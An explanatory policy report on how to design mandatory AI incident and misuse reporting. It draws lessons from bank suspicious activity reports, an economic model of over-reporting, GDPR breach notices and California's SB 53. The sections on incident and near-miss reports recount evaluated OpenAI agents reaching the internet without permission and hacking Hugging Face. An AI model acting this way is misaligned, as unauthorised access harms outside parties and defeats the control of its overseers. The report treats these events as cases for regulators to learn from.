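# How to design AI incident and misuse reporting so that the reports are useful

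## What mandatory reports are for and how they fail

Mandatory incident reporting is a legal duty on companies to tell a government body about certain events, usually harmful ones, that they are the first and sometimes the only ones to notice. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and banks have long had such duties, and some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have them too. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal tests and shows that they differ, but that most depend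 on harm that has already happened.

The case for such laws is that companies have information the government lacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, adds that a regulator who asks for reports of damage need not list every possible cause beforehand. That is attractive for AI, because its failures often surprise the people who built it. But a duty to report guarantees, at best, that reports arrive. Whether they do any good depends on what happens to them on the way, and banks have the longest record of that.

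### The life of a report

Suppose a bank customer who normally deposits a monthly salary starts bringing in $9,000 in cash twice a week. American banks must file a routine report on cash transactions above $10,000, so repeated deposits just below that amount may mean the customer is trying to avoid the report. A teller or monitoring software might flag the deposits to the bank's compliance officer, who investigates and must decide whether to send the government a suspicious activity report (SAR).

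Banks file suspicious activity reports (SARs) under the Bank Secrecy Act, a US law of 1970. The current rule, in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, applies to every bank. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009), a study by Congress's audit office, gives the main criteria. A bank must report a suspected crime involving $5,000 or more if it can identify a suspect, and $25,000 or more if it cannot. It must also report possible money laundering of $5,000 or more, and suspected wrongdoing by its own staff at any amount.

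The officer still has to judge whether to report the $9,000 deposits, because the customer may have opened a market stall. The manual that federal bank examiners use allowed for this judgement when GAO reviewed it. Examiners were to ask whether the bank had a sound process for deciding, and generally not to criticise a single decision against filing. In guidance issued with other agencies, NCUA (2025), the regulator of US credit unions, explains that the government encourages officers who decide not to file to write down why, but does not require it, and that a short statement is usually enough.

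An officer who does file has 30 days from first detecting the activity, or 60 if there is no suspect. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department. The bank must not let the customer find out that a report exists, but it may talk to the customer about possible fraud, according to Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*.

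The report then enters a database, and usually no particular official is waiting for it. The FBI, tax investigators, drug enforcement agents, local police and bank regulators can all search the database. GAO found teams of federal, state and local investigators who went through the filings from their area every month and picked out those that deserved a closer look. Other reports go unused until a detective searches for a name, perhaps years later, and finds an address or business partner that nobody knew about. Because a SAR that leads to no action in its first year may still prove useful, it is hard to say how many are wasted.

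The last stage is the weakest. Bank officials complained that they had no clear guidance on what law enforcement wanted or found useful. A compliance officer who never hears what became of a report has little to go on except the opinion of the examiner, who checks the bank's process rather than the usefulness of its reports. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the council of federal bank regulators, lists five components of an effective system: spotting unusual activity, managing the alerts, deciding whether to file, completing and filing the report, and watching for activity that continues. All five are internal to the bank, so a bank could do well on all of them even if no investigator ever opened its reports.

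An AI company's report goes through similar stages. Automated filters screen what users type and what the model produces, slower programs re-examine whatever the filters flag, and other monitors check the logs from time to time. Staff then have to separate real incidents from false alarms, which Sidhu and colleagues expect to get harder as the number of alerts grows. Automated monitors also miss many incidents. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Once the company knows of an event, somebody must decide whether the law covers it. In California, the report then goes to the Office of Emergency Services, but much of what happens next is still undecided. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study whose lead author is Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) includes how the state should sort the reports it receives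 among the open design choices.

### Three kinds of AI report

An *incident report* describes something the company's own system did, or something that happened to that system. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). A report on that event has to explain what the models did and which controls failed to stop them.

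A *misuse report* concerns a person. For example, a company might tell the authorities about a user who asked its chatbot for help planning an attack with explosives. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists such help among the harms to which general-purpose AI has already contributed.

A *near-miss report* covers an event that did no harm but easily could have. The weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion show what such an event might look like. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI staff had seen agents (models that act on their own over many steps) reaching the internet without permission. A security tool later raised an alarm about suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided to let the evaluation continue. If they had stopped it and nothing else had gone wrong, the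 episode would have been a near miss, and outsiders might never have heard of it.

Banks' experience with SARs applies more to misuse reports than to incident reports, because a SAR is nearly always about a customer. In an incident report, the company describes its own failure, so it has reasons to keep quiet that a bank reporting a customer does not have. Aviation and medicine, where pilots and hospitals report their own mistakes, are better guides for incident reports.

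### What the reports are for

Governments collect reports for at least four purposes, and a report that serves one of them well can be nearly useless for another.

For *emergency response*, speed matters most. The recipient needs to know what is happening, whether it is still going on, who is in danger and whom to call, and can learn the cause later. Banks, for example, must already notify law enforcement directly, as well as filing the SAR, when a suspected crime needs immediate attention. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest requiring a short notice soon after discovery and the results of the investigation later.

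*Enforcement* needs records that prove which people and companies did what, who knew about it, and when. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to it, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). In such a case, when staff first saw a warning may matter more than the technical flaw the agents exploited.

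For *learning*, an engineer at a rival company who wants to avoid the same accident needs the causes in detail, including the embarrassing ones, but not the names. Near misses are valuable because they are far more common than serious accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 percent of the reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none, so a hospital that studied only the serious cases would have ignored most of its evidence.

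*Statistics* require the same definitions and fields from every company, year after year, and some measure of how much activity the events came out of. Frase and Dixon's *AI Incident Collection* illustrates the drawback of this uniformity with the two bank reports. The routine report on cash above $10,000 has fixed fields and is easy to analyse, but criminals learned to move money in ways that did not trigger it. The SAR, with its free text and changing categories, is messier but much better at catching something new. A rise in reports also doesn't necessarily mean a matching rise in crime. SAR filings by banks and similar institutions roughly quadrupled, from about 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007, but the people GAO interviewed attributed the growth mainly to monitoring software and well-publicised penalties.

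Enforcement and learning are the purposes that conflict most sharply. A candid account that helps other engineers can also help a prosecutor, and companies know this. Wei and Heim find that systems built for both goals are rare in practice. US aviation separates the two. Pilots and other staff can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use those reports to punish anyone. California separates them less. Ziosi and her co-authors describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, but the frontier developers that are supposed to supply this evidence can see that the state also takes AI companies to court.

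### Precision, recall and base rate

Three quantities help in judging a reporting regime. *Precision* is the share of filed reports that concern a matter worth acting on. *Recall* is the share of matters worth acting on that get reported. The *base rate* is how common such matters are among all the events a company looks at, reported or not.

Suppose an AI company's monitoring finds 100,000 odd events in a year, of which 100 are serious enough to deserve a government's attention. Under a wide filing rule, staff report 90 of the serious events and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Under a narrow rule, they report only 50 of the serious events but far fewer of the harmless ones.

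| Filing rule | Serious events reported | Harmless events reported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 90 | 999 | 8% | 90% |
| Narrow | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |

Under the wide rule, staff judge 99 percent of harmless events correctly, yet eleven of every twelve reports are useless. This happens without anyone being careless or cowardly, because harmless events are so numerous that even a small error rate produces far more useless reports than useful ones. If one event in ten were serious, the same error rates would make about 91 percent of reports useful. A high share of useless reports is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that companies are filing to protect themselves. The problem is probably worse for misuse reports, since a popular chatbot has an enormous number of users and very few of them are planning a bombing.

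Which rule is better depends on how many reports the agency can investigate and how well it chooses them. Suppose it can investigate 200 a year. Under the narrow rule it investigates all 100 reports and finds 50 serious matters. Under the wide rule it receives 1,089 reports, and if it picks 200 at random it will find about 17 serious matters, a third as many, even though the wide rule has higher recall. Good triage, meaning a quick sorting of reports by urgency and importance, can reverse this. If serious matters are about three times as common in the 200 chosen reports as in the full set, the agency will find as many as under the narrow rule, and with better sorting it will find more.

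Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. An agency can review a sample of its reports to see which ones mattered, but it has no list of unreported events. Researchers can sometimes estimate the share of events that get reported. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US regulator's reporting systems. A similar estimate would be hard to make for AI incidents recorded only in a company's own logs.

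### Useless volume and silence

A reporting regime can fail when officials receive so many low-value reports that they cannot find the ones that matter. Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly inclusive criteria in other fields have risked "drowning signal in noise". Some of these reports result from honest error of the kind in the table. Others may be defensive filings, which a company makes mainly to avoid blame. Most of the bank representatives GAO interviewed about defensive filing said it had added to the rise in SARs. Officials at FinCEN and one of the bank regulators said their own analyses had found little sign of it, and the government officials GAO interviewed knew of no way to measure what share of SARs were defensive.

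Mandatory reporting can also fail in the opposite way. A serious event may go unreported because nobody detects it, because it falls outside the legal test, or because the company hides it or argues that it need not be reported. Bommasani and colleagues note low compliance even with some mandatory reporting, such as that of adverse reactions to vaccines. California's position was that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public learned of the hack anyway because OpenAI announced it, but it would be unwise to count on companies to do so every time. OpenAI itself then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

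The obvious ways to reduce under-reporting are to lower the reporting threshold and increase the penalties for failing to report. Both push companies to file when in doubt. When serious incidents are rare, most doubtful events are harmless, so the number of reports grows much faster than the number of serious cases among them. Raising the threshold or easing the pressure to file reduces the volume, but it removes serious cases along with trivial ones. Bommasani and colleagues had advised California to start with a tightly defined set of harms and widen it with experience. That is sensible protection against a flood of trivial reports, but until the definition is widened, incidents outside it can go unreported.

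American bank regulation is moving away from an emphasis on volume. FinCEN (2026) has proposed letting banks focus their anti-money-laundering work on higher-risk activity and cut what it regards as unnecessary burden. The plan was still a proposal in late October, when Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

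A government that only raises or lowers the reporting threshold has to trade missed incidents against noise, but a better-drawn rule can sometimes bring in more reports of serious incidents without adding much noise. Some US states exempted stolen data from their breach-notification laws if the data was encrypted. Companies then stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key and could read the data. Some states closed this gap, so companies had to report these serious breaches but still didn't have to report harmless ones. A study that Wei and Heim cite found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in those states. Complaints are an indirect measure, and the fall may reflect companies taking more care as much as it reflects more reporting.

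## Why companies report too much, and when they report too little

When a company is unsure whether to report an event, a needless report wastes some staff time, but failing to report a serious event can bring a large penalty if the authorities learn that the company kept quiet. This difference explains much of the pressure on banks to file when in doubt. It explains much less about incident reports, which can themselves harm the company that files them.

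### The filing decision

Let c be the cost of filing one report. Let F be the penalty for failing to file, including legal fees and lost reputation as well as the fine. Let q be the probability that the event later proves serious and that the authorities hold the missing report against the company. Staying silent then has an expected cost of q × F, and a company that minimises its own costs will file whenever q × F is greater than c. In other words, it files every event for which q is above the cutoff

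q* = c / F.

If a report costs $200 to prepare and the penalty for not reporting is $1 million, reporting is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a penalty is above 1 in 5,000. An officer who is 99.9 percent sure that nobody will ever hold an event against the company should still report it, even if nobody will read the report.

An invented example shows how this affects the agency that receives the reports. A company's monitoring flags 100,000 events in a year, of which 100 are serious. Staff cannot tell which, but they can sort the events into three groups by how bad they look. Group A has 200 events, 60 of them serious. Group B has 4,000, with 30 serious, and group C has the remaining 95,800, with 10 serious. If every serious event the company leaves out eventually comes to light and brings the penalty, q is the share of serious events in each group: 30 percent in A, 0.75 percent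 in B and slightly more than 0.01 percent in C. Filing a report costs 1 unit. The agency can read 400 reports a year and, when it receives more, picks which to read at random.

| Penalty | Cutoff | Groups filed | Reports | Serious events reported | Serious events the agency finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | A | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | A and B | 4,200 | 90 | about 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | A, B and C | 100,000 | 100 | 0.4 |

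With the highest penalty, the company reports every serious event, but in about two years out of three the agency finds none of them. Reporting this way is still sensible for the company, because filing group C costs 95,800 units, while leaving it out would cost 100,000 in expected penalties.

Good triage would limit the damage here too, because an agency that could immediately recognise the group A events would find 60 serious cases under any of the three penalties. But it can recognise them only if the reports still contain the information the company's staff used to tell group A from group C.

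The cutoff depends only on the ratio of c to F, so making reports cheaper has the same effect as making penalties heavier. Software can now write these reports. Thomson Reuters, which sells compliance services, counts more than 4.1 million SARs in 2025, a record and almost 8 percent more than in 2024, and expects AI agents to cause a further surge. FinCEN once estimated that a compliance officer needs between half an hour and three hours to complete a SAR. If an officer only has to spend a minute approving a draft, the labour cost falls by a factor of at least 30, and the cutoff falls with it, without any change in the law.

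### Takáts's model

The economist Előd Takáts formally models this problem with a bank and a government in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006; final version published in an economics journal in 2011). The title refers to the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when the wolf did.

The model contains a single money transfer, which may or may not be laundering. The bank wants to maximise its profit. The government wants to limit the harm from laundering without spending more than that is worth, and it counts the bank's costs as well as its own. Events then happen in this order:

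1. Chance determines whether the transfer is legal or laundering. Laundering is the less likely of the two.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it pays, it receives a signal, high or low, that is right more often than not but never certain.
3. If the bank has monitored, it decides whether to file a report. A bank that has not monitored cannot file, because a SAR requires details that it does not have.
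4. The government sees whether there is a report and decides how hard to investigate. More effort costs more and gives it a better chance of discovering the truth.
5. If the government discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting a legal transfer.

A short report cannot convey everything the bank's staff knew about the customer, and nobody can reconstruct that knowledge later to check whether the staff judged well. So the government can act only on whether the bank filed a report.

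If the bank reports every transfer, the government learns nothing about which ones are laundering. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering and that the bank's signal is right nine times in ten. The bank gets a high signal for 90 of the laundering transfers and for 90 of the 900 legal ones. Laundering therefore makes up half of the 180 transfers with a high signal, but only about 1.2 percent (10 of 820) of those with a low signal. If the bank reports only the transfers with a high signal, the government can focus on those. If it reports all 1,000, the government cannot tell the two groups apart and must still treat each transfer as having a 10 percent chance of being laundering, as it did before it received any reports.

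The bank gains nothing from a successful prosecution, so it would not monitor transfers without a fine. But the fine must be small enough that the bank leaves low-signal transfers unreported. The bank does that only if the expected fine for such a transfer is no greater than the cost of a report. The expected fine is the fine times the chance that the transfer is laundering, times the chance that the government finds out. This is the cutoff rule with q split into those two probabilities.

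Takáts finds that the outcome depends on the size of the fine:

- With a very low fine, the bank does not monitor and the government investigates blindly.
- With a moderate fine, the bank monitors and reports only the high signals, which is the best possible result.
- With a very high fine, the bank monitors and reports everything. The reports are then worthless, and society is worse off than with no fine at all, because the bank has spent money on monitoring and filing for nothing.

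As fines increase, the number of prosecutions rises and then falls back to where it began. Takáts calls this the Information Laffer curve, after the tax theory that a high enough tax rate brings in less revenue. Suppose that, with its best effort, the government's chance of discovering the truth about a transfer equals the probability that the transfer is laundering. With selective reports, it catches about 45 of the 100 launderers in the example. With no reports, or with a report on every transfer, it catches 10. Its average chance of discovery per transfer is 10 percent in all three cases, though concentrated effort is more expensive in the model.

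A moderate fine can work only if monitoring a transfer costs at most (1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ) times as much as a report, where α is the share of transfers that are laundering and δ is the probability that the signal is right. In the example, the limit is 7.2 times. If monitoring costs more, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor its transfers will also make it report all of them.

When money laundering becomes more harmful, the government has reason to investigate harder, so it discovers more of what banks have left out of their reports. That alone puts more pressure on banks to report. Takáts concludes that fines should then go down to keep the pressure constant, and that the Patriot Act, the US law that raised them after the attacks of September 11, 2001, was intuitive but mistaken. A government that responds to an AI disaster with both heavier penalties for missing reports and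 a larger investigation unit would increase the pressure on companies to report in two ways.

### Evidence and remedies

Takáts's evidence is a set of American trends. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's fines for neglecting SAR duties then rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks and similar institutions increased their yearly SAR filings by an average of about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering stayed roughly level.

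These figures fit the model, but they are only a few years of national totals, and American law enforcement changed a great deal after 2001. Prosecutors could have brought fewer laundering cases because they had other priorities. The rise in filings has competing explanations too. In the model of Gao and co-authors (2022), banks that are short of profit adopt lax reporting policies, which attract criminals, and the extra crime produces more SARs. They find more SARs in counties where banks face stronger competition, lower profits and thin capital reserves. If so, part of the growth in filings reflects more laundering rather than more fear. Both explanations could be true, and there is European evidence for the sequence that Takáts describes. Meinzer (2025), in *Know your red flags*, links a sharp increase in filings to awareness that grew after record fines on large banks. *Do More Suspicious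 Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (2025) examines the effect on prosecutions in a larger data set, which covers the European Union.

Takáts proposes lower fines, a period in which supervisors promise not to fine banks that report well, and, more unusually, a fee that banks pay for each report. In the 100,000-event example, a fee of 99 units would raise the cost of a report from 1 to 100. With a penalty of 10,000, the cutoff would go back up to 1 percent and the company would file only group A, as it does when the penalty is 100. Unlike a lower fine, the fee leaves the bank with a strong reason to monitor. Takáts justifies the fee on the grounds that each report makes all the others a little less informative, and the bank that files it does not bear that harm. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole so that banks did not lose out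 on average.

Takáts offers these as suggestions for debate, and a government that tried them would need to know roughly what range of fines works. In the model, setting the fine too low is safer than setting it too high, because both mistakes leave the government without information but only too high a fine makes banks waste effort. That advice is less reassuring when the rare serious event could kill many people, because a report that nobody read in time can still help investigators afterwards, whereas a bank that never monitored has nothing to give them.

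### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption that the government punishes only missing reports is close to the truth for American banks. Richards, an expert quoted by Thomson Reuters, has never heard of a financial institution getting in trouble for filing too many SARs. Every SAR sanction that Richards knows of concerned missing or late reports. Still, filing too many carries some risk. An article on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' writing, warns that a sudden surge of low-value SARs after an enforcement action can look like a sign of weak internal controls. The article names fear of criticism from examiners as the main motive for defensive filing, so examiners could presumably reduce defensive filing without any change in the fines.

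Treating a report as a bare yes or no is less realistic, since tax investigators often search the written accounts in SARs, according to Mondaq. Irrelevant reports do little harm to an investigator who already has a name, because the search skips them. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that is critical of these reports, says that only 11.7 percent of the US tax agency's criminal investigations began with a SAR. That figure leaves out cases in which investigators found a useful SAR after they had started. Excess volume does the most damage when reports have to work as an alarm. Tax investigators in large districts download thousands of SARs every month and must sort them quickly, and the article quotes one as saying that "if everything is important, then nothing is important". An ongoing AI incident needs an alarm, so the model applies more strongly to it than to an archive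 of old transactions.

The model also assumes that nobody can check afterwards what the bank knew. This fits AI companies poorly, because they usually have dated logs, alerts and staff messages. If the law makes companies keep these records, a regulator can judge whether a decision not to report was reasonable at the time, and does not have to punish every omission that turned out badly. Staff who trusted the regulator to do this would have less reason to report everything.

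The model also assumes that the government discovers some of the cases that banks leave out. Police come across laundering while they investigate other crimes, so a bank that ignores a suspicious customer runs a real risk of being caught. An event inside an AI company may leave no trace outside it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. If these sources rarely reveal internal events, q is close to zero for those events, and even a very large penalty gives companies little reason to report them.

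### Reporting a customer and reporting oneself

Takáts's argument for lower fines assumes that banks are honest informants and not the criminals themselves. That is broadly right for suspicious activity reports (SARs), and most of the harm from a mistaken report falls on the customer. American banks once wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate and Senate majority leader, for possible money laundering. An AI company that files a misuse report is in much the same position. If it reports a harmless user, the user bears most of the harm. But if it fails to report someone who goes on to commit an attack, it will have to explain why to the victims' families and to a court. Companies will therefore tend to over-report.

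An incident report exposes the company that files it. Let L be the loss that follows when outsiders learn of the event: lawsuits, departing customers, closer supervision. If the company reports, it pays c + L for certain. If it stays silent, it suffers only if outsiders discover the event and conclude that it should have reported. Call the probability of that d. The company then pays both the loss and the penalty, so silence costs d × (F + L) on average. It will report only if d is greater than

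(c + L) / (F + L).

When L is zero, the cutoff is c / F, as before. As L grows, the cutoff climbs towards 1, so the company reports only what it expects outsiders to discover anyway. According to the certification company HITRUST, the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Suppose that a report costs $10,000 to prepare and that exposure would cost the company $20 million. The company then expects to lose less by staying silent unless the chance of discovery is above 95 percent. If exposure cost it nothing, it would report whenever that chance was above 1 percent. A fine of $100 million would lower the 95 percent cutoff to about 17 percent, so there is a good argument that heavier penalties would help with reports of this kind, unlike with SARs.

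The loss from exposure also tends to grow with the seriousness of the event, which can reverse the usual pattern. A bank has more reason to file a report the more suspicious a customer looks, but a company reporting on itself can admit trivial faults with little harm and loses the most by admitting its worst failures. A regulator could therefore receive many reports of minor faults from a company that has left out its most serious ones. Serious harm is harder to hide when it has victims, as it usually does, because they tend to speak out. The events most likely to go unreported are therefore serious ones that nobody outside the company has noticed, which include most near misses.

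Uncertainty about the law also has opposite effects on the two kinds of report. A bank that is unsure whether a transfer counts as suspicious will file to be safe, while a company that is unsure whether its own failure counts as an incident has a reason not to file. The Hugging Face hack shows how unclear the law can be. California placed it below SB 53's threshold, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch 2026) argues that it was reportable under the European law and that future incidents may not be.

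After OpenAI disclosed the hack, California's attorney general subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and later filed the lawsuit. OpenAI might have faced both even if it had announced nothing, since the victim was another company that could have spoken up. OpenAI also asked for a stronger law, which would be surprising if it regretted the disclosure. But a lawyer at another AI company, deciding what to do about an event that no outsider has noticed, will probably count the subpoena and the lawsuit as part of L.

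Reports to California may harm a company less than public announcements. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the Office of Emergency Services might not make the reports accessible to the public. But it also notes that their consequences are unclear, and a cautious company may assume they will be bad.

Fear of exposure can also limit what a company finds out about an incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, says that companies worried about liability turn to lawyers before safety engineers and hide the findings of their investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It reports signs of this in cyber insurance and says there is no reason AI should be different. If the lawyers keep the investigation short, the company may never learn the cause, so even an honest report will not include it. Companies may also stay silent to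 protect trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which covers security incidents involving AI agents, cites the Biological Weapons Convention, where worries about exposing intellectual property have contributed to under-reporting.

A company can avoid the penalty for not reporting by filing a report that reveals as little as possible. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), encountered this soon after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law, took effect in May 2018. The law requires organisations to report breaches of personal data within 72 hours. In *CBI Cyber Security*, a speech to business leaders, ICO deputy commissioner Dipple-Johnstone (2018) complained of callers who said that a breach had affected lots of customers but that their company's general counsel had not authorised them to say more. Some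 of the gaps were innocent, since nobody knows everything about a breach within three days, but a gap is not innocent when a lawyer refuses to release facts that the company already has.

Economists' standard answer to the problem of self-reporting is to treat those who come forward better than those who are caught. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, found that such schemes save the authorities the work of detection and replace an uncertain punishment with a certain one. A company will prefer the certain punishment only if it is no worse than the risk of staying silent. A government can adjust its own fines to achieve this, and legal protections can reduce other parts of L, but neither can stop customers from leaving. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests confidential reporting, as in aviation, because a report could otherwise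 give a company a reputation for building unsafe agents. Charging a fee for each incident report would add to the strong reasons companies already have not to file one.

A company's willingness to report an incident may depend on whether the report incriminates it. If outsiders attack several AI companies with the same trick, each company is a victim and may benefit from the others' warnings. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that reporting systems may work better for risks of this kind, where the reporters share an interest in the result. If a chatbot refused to help a would-be bomber, reporting it makes the company look careful, but if the chatbot gave the bomber usable instructions, the report is evidence against the company. A company might therefore be quicker to report users its safeguards stopped than users its model helped, although the police need to hear about the second group more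 urgently.

### When companies over-report their own failures

Companies sometimes flood a regulator with reports about themselves. In the first three months of the GDPR, the ICO received about 500 calls a week on its breach reporting line. In about a third of them, the caller decided after talking to ICO staff that the breach did not need reporting. Dipple-Johnstone attributed the over-reporting to organisations that wanted to be transparent, wanted to manage a perceived risk, or believed they had to report everything. The ICO expected the problem to fade as people learned the rules, but a year into the GDPR, the law firm Pinsent Masons described a backlog at the ICO and clients who reported as a precaution. Dipple-Johnstone (2019) then warned, in *Le point de vue de James Dipple-Johnstone*, that an "avalanche of notifications" might suggest poor risk analysis and attract unwanted attention.

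The formula suggests why this happened. The penalty for not reporting was high, up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is more, according to Pinsent Masons. Exposure usually did companies little harm, because the ICO closed many thousands of incidents a year with advice and no fine, and a misdirected email does not ruin a company's reputation. Discovery was a real possibility, since the people whose data had leaked might complain. The legal test was also whether a breach was "likely to result in a risk" to people's rights, which the law firm Taylor Wessing describes as a relatively low bar.

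The European Commission has proposed raising that bar to a "high risk". In the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* statement, the EU's data protection authorities support the change and expect it to reduce the burden on organisations without weakening the protection of personal data. They receive the reports and evidently think they can do without many of them. The proposal was not yet law on August 20, 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026).

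AI companies in California are not in this position today. SB 53 has a narrow test and a much smaller maximum fine, and it gives the state few ways to discover an unreported event. A law that covered near misses could change that, especially if it combined a vague definition with large fines and strict confidentiality. Confidentiality would make each report nearly harmless to the company, which could use software to write up every odd event in its logs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use false incident reports to distract regulators from real ones. A company with something to hide could do the same with true reports, by filing its one serious incident among several thousand trivial ones.

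## What bank reports show about volume, use and quality

Takáts's model predicts that, past a certain point, more pressure on banks brings in more reports but less information. Governments count the reports they receive, so the prediction about volume is easy to check. Checking whether information falls requires some way of telling good reports from bad ones. American agencies mostly measure how often investigators use the reports, which is not the same as quality, and the better evidence on quality comes from Italy.

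### The number of reports

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the latest American totals for SARs and for currency reports, the routine reports on large cash transactions.

| Fiscal year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARs | 4.3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 4.8 million |
| Currency reports | 20.6 million | 20.9 million | 20.5 million | 21.5 million |

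The 2025 figure is equivalent to about 13,000 SARs a day. It is higher than Thomson Reuters' total for the same year, so the two were evidently counted differently. On either count, the number has grown by more than three-quarters since 2019, when it was 2.3 million according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020).

A few companies produce much of this volume. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* attributes about 45 percent of that year's SARs to ten filers, although some 335,000 institutions and other filers send FinCEN reports of some kind. A policy change in a few compliance departments can therefore move the national total. AI reports will have the same problem because only a handful of companies count as frontier developers. A jump in the number of reports from one year to the next may mean only that one company has changed its reporting policy.

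Banks discard far more warnings than they pass on. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* describes 19 large American banks, all members of the institute, which lobbies for them. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed a little over 640,000 SARs, or about one for every 25 alerts. They employed more than 14,000 people on this and related duties, at a cost of about $2.4 billion. These banks were not reporting everything that looked odd, whereas Takáts's model predicts that banks will do so when fines are very high. The ratio is only rough evidence, because one SAR can cover several alerts and a bank can set its software to raise an alert at almost anything.

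### What a higher dollar threshold removes

The simplest way to get fewer reports is to raise the dollar thresholds that trigger them. FinCEN estimated, in figures published by GAO, that if both thresholds had been doubled in 2018, banks would have filed 65 percent fewer currency reports but only 21 percent fewer suspicious activity reports (SARs).

The two kinds of report respond so differently because a currency report depends only on the amount, and most cash transactions that trigger one are below $20,000. A SAR also requires suspicion, and the suspicious activity that banks report usually involves $10,000 or more anyway.

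Even the 21 percent is probably too high, because banks can still report amounts below the threshold. In 2018 they filed over 44,000 such SARs, about 5 percent of their total. Some will have concerned a bank's own staff, whom it must report at any amount, but others were presumably voluntary. Three of the six industry associations GAO interviewed did not expect a higher SAR threshold to save banks much money. One reason they gave was that a bank runs no risk by filing a SAR the law does not require.

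Law enforcement officials opposed the change for a different reason. They said the kind of activity can matter more than the amount, as with human trafficking or terrorist financing. If they are right, a higher threshold reduces the number of reports without improving precision much, because the small cases it removes can be important.

A threshold for one kind of report can also lead to reports of another kind. Splitting up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 threshold for currency reports is an offence called structuring, which banks must report in a SAR. In 2018, about 28 percent of banks' SARs involved possible structuring. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) therefore suggests that raising the threshold might also reduce the number of SARs.

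That threshold has stayed at $10,000 since 1972, when $10,000 was worth about as much as $72,880 in 2023. If the government had adjusted it for inflation, institutions would have filed at least 90 percent fewer currency reports in every year since 2014. Inflation widened the reporting duty this much without anyone deciding to widen it. Any reporting law that defines serious damage as a fixed sum of money will widen in the same way unless somebody updates the sum.

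### How many reports get used

Published estimates of the share of bank reports that get used range from less than 1 percent to 100 percent. The organisations that produced them have different interests and, more importantly, count different things.

| Share of reports | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of SARs | FBI officials, in GAO | FBI software searches the report |
| At least 60% of SARs | FinCEN officials, in GAO | A law enforcement agency has "reviewed" the report |
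| 4% of SARs (median bank) | Bank Policy Institute | Law enforcement contacts the bank to follow up |
| 5.4% of currency reports | GAO | An agency opens or downloads the report in FinCEN's portal |
| 0.44% of currency reports (average bank) | Bank Policy Institute | Law enforcement contacts the bank to follow up |

FinCEN runs the database and the FBI is one of its heaviest users, so both have reason to present the reports as valuable. The Bank Policy Institute's members pay to produce the reports and would like to produce fewer. GAO works for Congress and has less at stake.

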